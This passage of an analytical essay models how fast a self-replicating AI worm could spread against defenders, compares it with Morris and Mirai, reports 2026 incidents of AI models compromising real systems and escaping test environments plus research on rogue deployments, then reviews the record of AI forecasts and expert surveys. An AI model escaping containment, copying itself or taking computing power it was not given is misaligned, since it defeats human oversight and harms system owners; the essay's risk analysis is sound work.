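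The condition is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that each host needs 40 hours to make a copy, which is about the middle of Anthropic's range for Qwen3.5-9B and amounts to 0.6 copies a day. Without any removals, the population doubles every 40 hours. If defenders remove a fraction *d* of the hosts each day, the population is multiplied over 40 hours by

2 × (1 − *d*)^(40/24).

It grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. When defenders remove half of the hosts every day, the number is 0.63, and 10,000 hosts dwindle to about ten in 25 days. When they remove only 10 per cent a day, the number is 1.68. The population then doubles every 2.2 days, and ten hosts become 10,000 in about 22 days. (A rougher calculation, which adds 0.6 copies per host per day continuously, gives a doubling time of 1.4 days. It is too fast because it lets new hosts produce copies before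 they have had 40 hours to make one.)

The table applies the same formula to other set-up times. Its last row assumes that only 45 per cent of attempts succeed, which was the small model's unaided success rate in Anthropic's installation test. The removal rates are illustrative because nobody has measured how quickly people would find such a system.

| Time per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Doubling time, no removals | Doubling time, 10% removed daily | Daily removal that stops growth |
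|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | All | 1.2 days | 1.4 days | 45% |
| 40 hours | All | 1.7 days | 2.2 days | 34% |
| 51 hours | All | 2.1 days | 3.1 days | 28% |
| 40 hours | 45% | 3.1 days | 5.9 days | 20% |

Even the slowest system in the table survives unless people remove a fifth of its hosts every day. A company with a security team could probably do this on its own network, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for television boxes in private homes, which nobody monitors.

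The formula leaves out several things that would help defenders. Vulnerable devices run out, so hosts spend longer looking for new ones. A single measure can also remove many hosts at once, such as a large internet provider blocking the connection the worm uses. But a device can catch the worm again the next day if someone cleans it without fixing the flaw. An agent might also learn to hide better, which would lower the removal rate over time.

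Anthropic proposes conventional defences. It suggests that internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem. Engadget reports that providers did this very effectively during the Mirai outbreak. Anthropic also recommends regulation, citing a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. In terms of the formula, notifying and restricting customers raises the removal rate, while regulation of this kind makes new hosts harder to find.

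### What happened with Morris and Mirai

Two earlier outbreaks show that the speed of removal depends heavily on who maintains the machines. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking the answer. The copies piled up and slowed the machines until people noticed. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days.

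The Morris worm spread much faster than Anthropic's hypothetical self-copying system could, yet it died out quickly. Almost every infected machine had an administrator who knew how to repair it, and many of these administrators knew each other.

Mirai infected routers and cameras, which people rarely look after. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), which Bailey co-wrote, reconstructed its history. In its early hours the number of infected devices doubled about every 76 minutes, roughly 40 times as fast as in the 2.2-day example. Within a day the number reached tens of thousands. It then held at 200,000 to 300,000 for a time, as devices dropped out about as fast as Mirai infected new ones, and later peaked at about 600,000. American authorities caught Mirai's creators, but the creators had already published the code, and other people kept launching new versions.

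A slow AI worm on household devices would have Mirai's advantages in hiding but not its speed, and it is unclear whether the hiding or the slowness would matter more. Defenders would have weeks to react instead of hours, but Mirai drew public attention through its enormous attacks, and a system that only kept itself running might go unnoticed for a long time. However, it would put a heavy load on each device, so a television box that spends days running part of a language model may start to stutter when its owner watches something.

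People also fixed mistakes in Mirai and wrote new versions. An AI worm would have to do this itself to count as replicating without human help.

### What happened outside tests in 2026

AI agents acted on real outside systems in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The test instructions described the environment as simulated, with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it connected. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had got out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

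These cases weaken the objection that agents succeed only against artificial targets, because some of the organisations' real defences failed. They are weaker evidence of how released products would behave, as Anthropic tested the models without the extra safeguards it puts on public versions.

Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one of the models uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal. Those systems had downloaded the program from where the model put it, and the report does not describe the program as copying itself or installing a model. Throughout these incidents, the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partner was paying for, and Anthropic could stop them at any time. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about whether a system could find its own processors or survive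 a takedown.

Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. If a company with complete records of its own models can overlook a break-in for months, outsiders could easily miss a small population of copies that nobody keeps records of.

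METR also published a report in 2026 on rogue deployments, in which an AI runs inside an AI company without permission. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, in his account of the report, attributes the motive for such deployments to training that rewards models for solving a problem by any means they can find. That is relevant to whether an agent might take computing power it had not been given. But a company's data centre has plenty of processors and already stores the weights, so a successful rogue deployment there would not show that a copy could survive on strangers' machines.

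As of December 2026, no AI system has been publicly confirmed to have replicated outside a test. Because the January incident came to light so late, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against a few hidden copies. It is much stronger evidence against anything the size of Mirai, which people would have noticed.

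## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2014

Researchers have predicted dates for major advances in AI since the 1950s, and almost all the dates that have passed were too early. People often cite this record against new forecasts, including forecasts of self-replication, but the best-known predictions are not a representative sample. Most of them also concern human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly any mental work a person can, which is a much larger goal than an agent that copies itself.

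### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, told the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. The printed version of the talk, Simon (1958), credits the content to both Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it.

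1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None did so by 1967. A plausible later candidate is a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though mathematicians had stated the conjecture themselves.
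3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the result was interesting. He did not say which critics would decide, so people can still argue about this one.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Some psychologists did adopt computer models, but most theories in 1967 took other forms.

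At least three of the four predictions therefore missed their dates. Simon still defended them in 1998, the year after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where he had published the chess prediction, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in their e-mails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that "some people never seem to learn". His view is defensible if a forecast only has to name things that will happen eventually, but anyone who had made plans for 1967 based on the predictions would have been badly misled.

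Some readers objected at once, including the mathematician Richard Bellman. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) mockingly offers forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's answer, *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), summarizes his complaint as being that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Forecasters do have an incentive to follow Bellman's principle, because optimistic predictions get attention immediately and the errors only show years later.

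### Why early successes misled

Simon and Newell were extrapolating from real programs. One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, proved theorems in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played checkers fairly well or played chess at a basic level. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

Simon thought the programs mattered because they used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search when no guaranteed method is practical. Computers could already solve problems stated in numbers, but most of a manager's work isn't numerical. In Simon's example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words. If a program could search by rules of thumb in one area, he saw no reason why programs could not soon solve larger and vaguer problems.

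One reason they did not is that the number of possibilities grows much faster than the size of the problem, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that examines every sequence of two moves, one by each side, looks at about 1,200 positions, but one that examines every sequence of six looks at about 1.8 billion. Good rules of thumb reduce these numbers, but a rule that works on a small problem may discard the right answer in a large one.

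The first AI researchers also believed that whatever explained great chess would explain human thought in general, according to a history cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. When a computer beat the world champion, it won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it couldn't do anything else. The broader conclusion would therefore have been wrong even if the chess prediction had come true on time.

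The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this reasoning in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that several branches of AI had made quick early progress and then stalled, and that people cope with ambiguity and notice what matters without following explicit rules. Many AI researchers dismissed him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but when he read the report he found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic rules of the time. The distinction matters because today's language models also run on digital computers.

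In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of the field's disappointing progress. His survey was published with replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. American officials had already cancelled their funding for machine translation after a 1966 report found no prospect of translating general scientific text by machine. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered "explosive growth". When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and the problems looked harder.

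### Simon, Minsky and *Life* magazine

Simon made his most quoted prediction in 1960, though people often date it to 1965, when he republished it in a book. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face.

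That seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage concerns relative productivity, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, should still leave the typing to him. The context softens Simon's picture of the job market more than it softens his claim about what machines could do. That claim was clearly false by 1980, or by 1985 on the later dating.

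Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He did not say how long a generation was, but if it was 30 years, the deadline was 1997. By then a computer could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but computers still could not do most office jobs.

The statistician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he put a "really useful artificial brain" 20 years away, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his guess was 1978. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine that far surpasses every human intellect. He was wrong each time, but he revised his date and gave ranges that anyone could check.

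In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". This is the most spectacular of the early predictions, but Minsky may never have made it. Darrach added that other researchers thought this optimistic and commonly said they would need 15 years.

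Minsky denied the quotation at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

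Minsky later said that he had been a realist in those years and shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were. The quotation in *Life* is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast, but his 1967 statement is authentic and was wrong.

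### The researchers who expected a long wait

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky and much more careful. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that attempts to simulate thought had only partly succeeded. He thought tasks like translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer, in which each function was spread across many components. This fairly describes the neural networks that later succeeded, although they run as software on conventional chips. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". He also warned that forecasts of technology are often too conservative, because people extend a straight line when growth is exponential.

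At the same panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, called these "nice bets" but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would still be alive.

The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts of AI. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that.

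Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer, 50 years, is longer than the median in almost every survey since. The respondents had only about five options, so someone who thought 35 years most likely may have rounded up to 50. Even so, nearly three quarters of them were right not to expect human-level AI by 1992.

The poll came just before a long period in which few experts discussed human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three published predictions from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. He concludes that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, rather than human-level AI. Some of those programs made money. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, and finds that people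 commonly exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

### The 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study the record of AI predictions systematically. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

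Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a source reported a group's opinions, he used the median estimate. Some forecasters gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged.

These rules affect the results. A prediction of "in about 100 years" gets a date 50 years later than one of "within about 100 years", though both probably mean much the same. The rule for groups also counts a poll of 67 scientists as one prediction, with the same weight as a single magazine article.

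Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). The experts often disagreed with each other by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement mainly on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades.

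A date about 20 years off is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to make the work sound important but too far off for anyone to refute during the forecaster's present career. But honest forecasts could cluster there too. Someone who thinks that every year brings a 3 per cent chance of human-level AI will always put the 50 per cent point 23 years ahead, until it happens. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed.

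Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. If the law were true, older forecasters would also predict clearly shorter waits, but a later check by AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

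### An error in a spreadsheet

The study's most quoted conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster had reached a date. In that column, "expert authority" meant relying on expert judgement without further argument, so experts who gave reasons counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

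Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, separating researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from others in AI.

| Group | Predicted human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

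The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. The table cannot show which group was most accurate, because the event had not happened.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, surveys and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding some missing predictions, which left 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives 2037 as the median date by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, that would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

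Armstrong and Sotala also found in 2012 that the 15 predictions already known to be wrong looked much like all the others, and took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts rejects this inference. Suppose that in 1990 three people had predicted human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two had failed and the third could still be right. The failures average 15 years and the whole set averages 20, although all three people made their predictions at the same time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the rest, so if they look the same, the newer predictions must differ from the old ones. In a more direct comparison, AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, which is a mild reason to doubt that forecasters were learning much.

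### What base rate this gives

All 15 predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong, so the simplest base rate is zero. Laplace's rule, a common adjustment for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the rate to 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. Someone could use that figure to dismiss a new forecast.

Neither number is very reliable. The 15 predictions were all wrong because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so they are closer to one observation than to 15. The dates in the other 80 predictions had not yet arrived, and since Armstrong's median date was 2030, at least half of the 95 dates are still in the future.

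So far, the record can also show only that forecasts were too early. A forecast of human-level AI within ten years can be proved wrong after ten years, but a forecast of two centuries cannot be proved too pessimistic until human-level AI exists. If it arrived next year, many cautious forecasts would also be wrong.

The sample is distorted further because it favours famous predictions. The six early predictions in the cleaned database all expected human-level AI within 30 years, but 42 per cent of the experts Michie surveyed at the time thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts found that public statements tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases, which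 is a good way to learn how forecasters go wrong but not how often they do.

By Muehlhauser's count, about 70 per cent of the database's 65 predictions come from three groups: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such a narrow collection. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes similar problems with long-range forecasts on other subjects, which are often too vague to judge and rarely come with a stated confidence.

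The largest difficulty is that human-level AI is a poor comparison for self-replication. A machine can fall far short of human ability in most jobs and still copy files, install software and break into badly protected computers. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only more work and money, from progress that needs a new insight, and consider grind much easier to predict. Human-level AI clearly needed new insights in 1957. By 2026 agents had already replicated in a laboratory, so that required no further insight, though surviving against determined defenders might.

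The chess prediction is the early prediction most similar to Anthropic's forecast, because it named one ability that a public contest could test. Computers took almost four times as long to fulfill it as Simon and Newell allowed. If Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026 were wrong by the same factor, small models would reach its threshold in late August 2027. One case does not justify that multiplier, and the starting points differ because computers barely played chess in 1957.

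The reasoning behind the 1957 predictions is more useful than their error rate. Simon and Newell had programs that worked on small, tidy problems, and they assumed that the remaining difficulties were of the same kind. It would be risky to assume the same about Anthropic's simplified network, which had unlocked devices and no defenders. Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have believed the optimists, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't really know, because he has already seen the outcome.

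## Expert surveys and forecasting contests since 2016

Surveys and forecasting contests put the same questions to many people and count every answer, including those of cautious researchers who would never publish a date and so would not appear in collections of famous predictions. Since 2016 the organisers have also asked about tasks and test scores only a few years ahead, so some of the answers can already be compared with results. These forecasters have been much more accurate than Simon or Minsky. Their worst errors came from underestimating progress, mostly on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and code.

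### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. She repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. From 2023 she invited authors from six venues instead of two.

The main question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. AI Impacts uses this term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also tells them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they estimate when such machines could exist, whether or not anyone uses them. A separate question asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

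| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date barely moved for six years, then moved 17 years earlier in less than two and a half. Another survey confirms the period of little change. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) analysed answers from 296 researchers, mostly given in late 2019, and found a 50 per cent date of 2060 for a slightly easier definition of human-level AI. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size in so small a group could be chance.

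Forecasts for some narrower tasks were already changing quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. The 2019 respondents apparently did not think that AI's improved writing brought human-level AI any closer.

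Most of the later fall in the forecast HLMI date came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Researchers who had expected such models on roughly that schedule would have had little reason to bring the date forward by 12 years. The revision suggests that many were surprised, even though their forecasts for particular tasks had been fairly good.

AI Impacts collected the latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite.

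That gap probably makes the dates later. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Like the AGI researchers in Armstrong and Sotala's data, the company researchers may be better informed or just more optimistic.

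A single date also does not show how uncertain the respondents were. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

### How the wording changes the date

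AI Impacts asks some respondents how many years it will take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, and asks others how likely HLMI is within a given number of years. In 2016 the median answer to the first question was 40 years for a 50 per cent chance, but the median probability given for HLMI within 40 years was only 30 per cent. If wording made no difference, that probability would have been about 50 per cent.

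Zhang and colleagues also found that people who started from a probability gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than people who started from a number of years. At that ratio, a 40-year timeline from someone who started from a number of years would be about 17 years from someone who started from a probability. The effect is less regular for narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked ten of them and found that starting from a number of years produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

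AI Impacts deals with this by giving each wording to about half of the respondents and combining the results. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines 1,714 answers this way. The combined date is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree. But AI Impacts used nearly the same questions in each survey, so changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any of the dates.

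The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the analysts fit a smooth curve through them. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and got 2061. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters and got 2058 from the same answers. Levermore gives 2056, which matches the 40-year answer on its own. These dates span five years, as much as the change between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so comparing surveys from different organisations is risky.

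The discrepancy between the table's two columns of dates is even larger. In 2024 the respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years after HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but the question was about when occupations could be automated, so deployment should not count. Perhaps respondents think of a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation" and of something on a screen when they read "task". They don't seem to have had a consistent picture of the future, which makes it hard to treat either date as a measurement.

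In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24 per cent expected it within two years, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and it defined artificial general intelligence as at least the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much easier standard to meet than HLMI. It therefore does not show that the expected date of HLMI has moved from 2042 to the present.

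### What happened to the tasks of 2016

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Respondents estimated when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a well-funded laboratory could do each one within a year if it tried. Levermore, who worked at the research group Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. To allow for the year a laboratory might need, he looked only at forecasts for the first five and a half years.

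He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Sorting his results by the probability the experts gave each task shows how well calibrated the experts were.

| Chance the experts gave | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49% | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 (50%) |

This is a good result for a first attempt at such forecasts. Levermore also calculated Brier scores, which measure how far probabilities were from outcomes. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or two thirds as long (0.29). So up to early 2023, they were neither clearly too optimistic nor clearly too pessimistic overall.

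They did misjudge particular fields, with advances in text and code generally coming earlier than they expected and those in games and robotics later. They expected that by about 2022 AI would fold laundry as well as a person and beat the best human players of StarCraft and Angry Birds, but Levermore counted all three as undone. They did not expect AI to write good Python code until 2026, but he counted it as done.

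Some of his verdicts are debatable. According to an edit note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the forum version of his post, he changed his mind about two tasks after publication, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Shifting every forecast sooner or later by a factor of 1.2 would have raised the revised score by only 0.03 or 0.04, so a small bias could easily go unnoticed in this data.

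Alexander opens *Through a Glass Darkly*, his essay on the survey, with the line "Nobody predicted the AI revolution, except for the 352 experts who were asked". Results up to February 2023 support his claim about the experts reasonably well. But Levermore stopped counting a month before the release of GPT-4, and at least one later result came far earlier than the experts expected. They had given AI a 50 per cent chance of winning the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The forecast was about a quarter of a century too late, even though the model did not sit the exam under contest conditions.

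The 2023 survey includes a milestone close to a step of self-replication. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 an AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it a little more) without help. Downloading is the part that matters for replication, because copying a model does not require fine-tuning. Agents in Palisade's experiments were already downloading models and installing them on other machines in 2026, about two years before the survey's date for the full milestone.

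### Contests with scored results

Forecasting contests, unlike most surveys, reward people for being right, and entrants often predict a number that everyone can look up later. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that pays prizes to accurate forecasters. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

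Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition problems for secondary-school students, and the best model in 2021 solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3 per cent, about what they had predicted for 2025. Their forecast for MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, was closer but also too low.

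The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific text. Google had it reason step by step and took the most common answer from many attempts. People extrapolating from 2021 scores could not easily have allowed for that combination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar case, in which models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work in steps. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

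The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow. On two of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, the result fell outside the range they had considered 90 per cent likely. This is a more serious fault than a low median, because forecasters who know that a new technique might appear can widen their ranges to allow for it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They exchanged arguments for several months and could revise their forecasts. Most of the questions were about catastrophes, but some were about AI progress over the following few years.

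One of these concerned a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

The Institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly collects numerical forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts' median forecast was that the best score on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 would be 14 per cent, and a model has since scored 33 per cent. In the table, forecasts are predicted scores unless marked as chances.

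| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognising actions in videos by June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognising images altered to fool the model by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
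| AI experts, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| Expert panel | Hard coding benchmark in 2026 | 14% | 33% |

Knowledge of the field seems to have helped forecasters. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the Olympiad question and three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the AI experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened and distrusting exciting stories, but this approach works badly when a technology improves faster than it has in the past.

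These errors are less independent than they look in the table. Language models improved faster than people expected, and the same improvement raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge and code, so someone who misjudged it would be wrong on most of the rows. The sizes of the errors are also lopsided, because a record score of 7 per cent can only stay the same or rise. But results could still have fallen below the median forecast, and on these language and coding tests they were above it every time.

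In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026), the Institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The public may be further off, since Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts. The heads of the leading AI companies expect far more progress than the median expert does. The experts' misses on benchmarks suggest that they should move their forecasts towards those of the company heads, but don't show how far.

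### Forecasts that moved later, and effects that fell short

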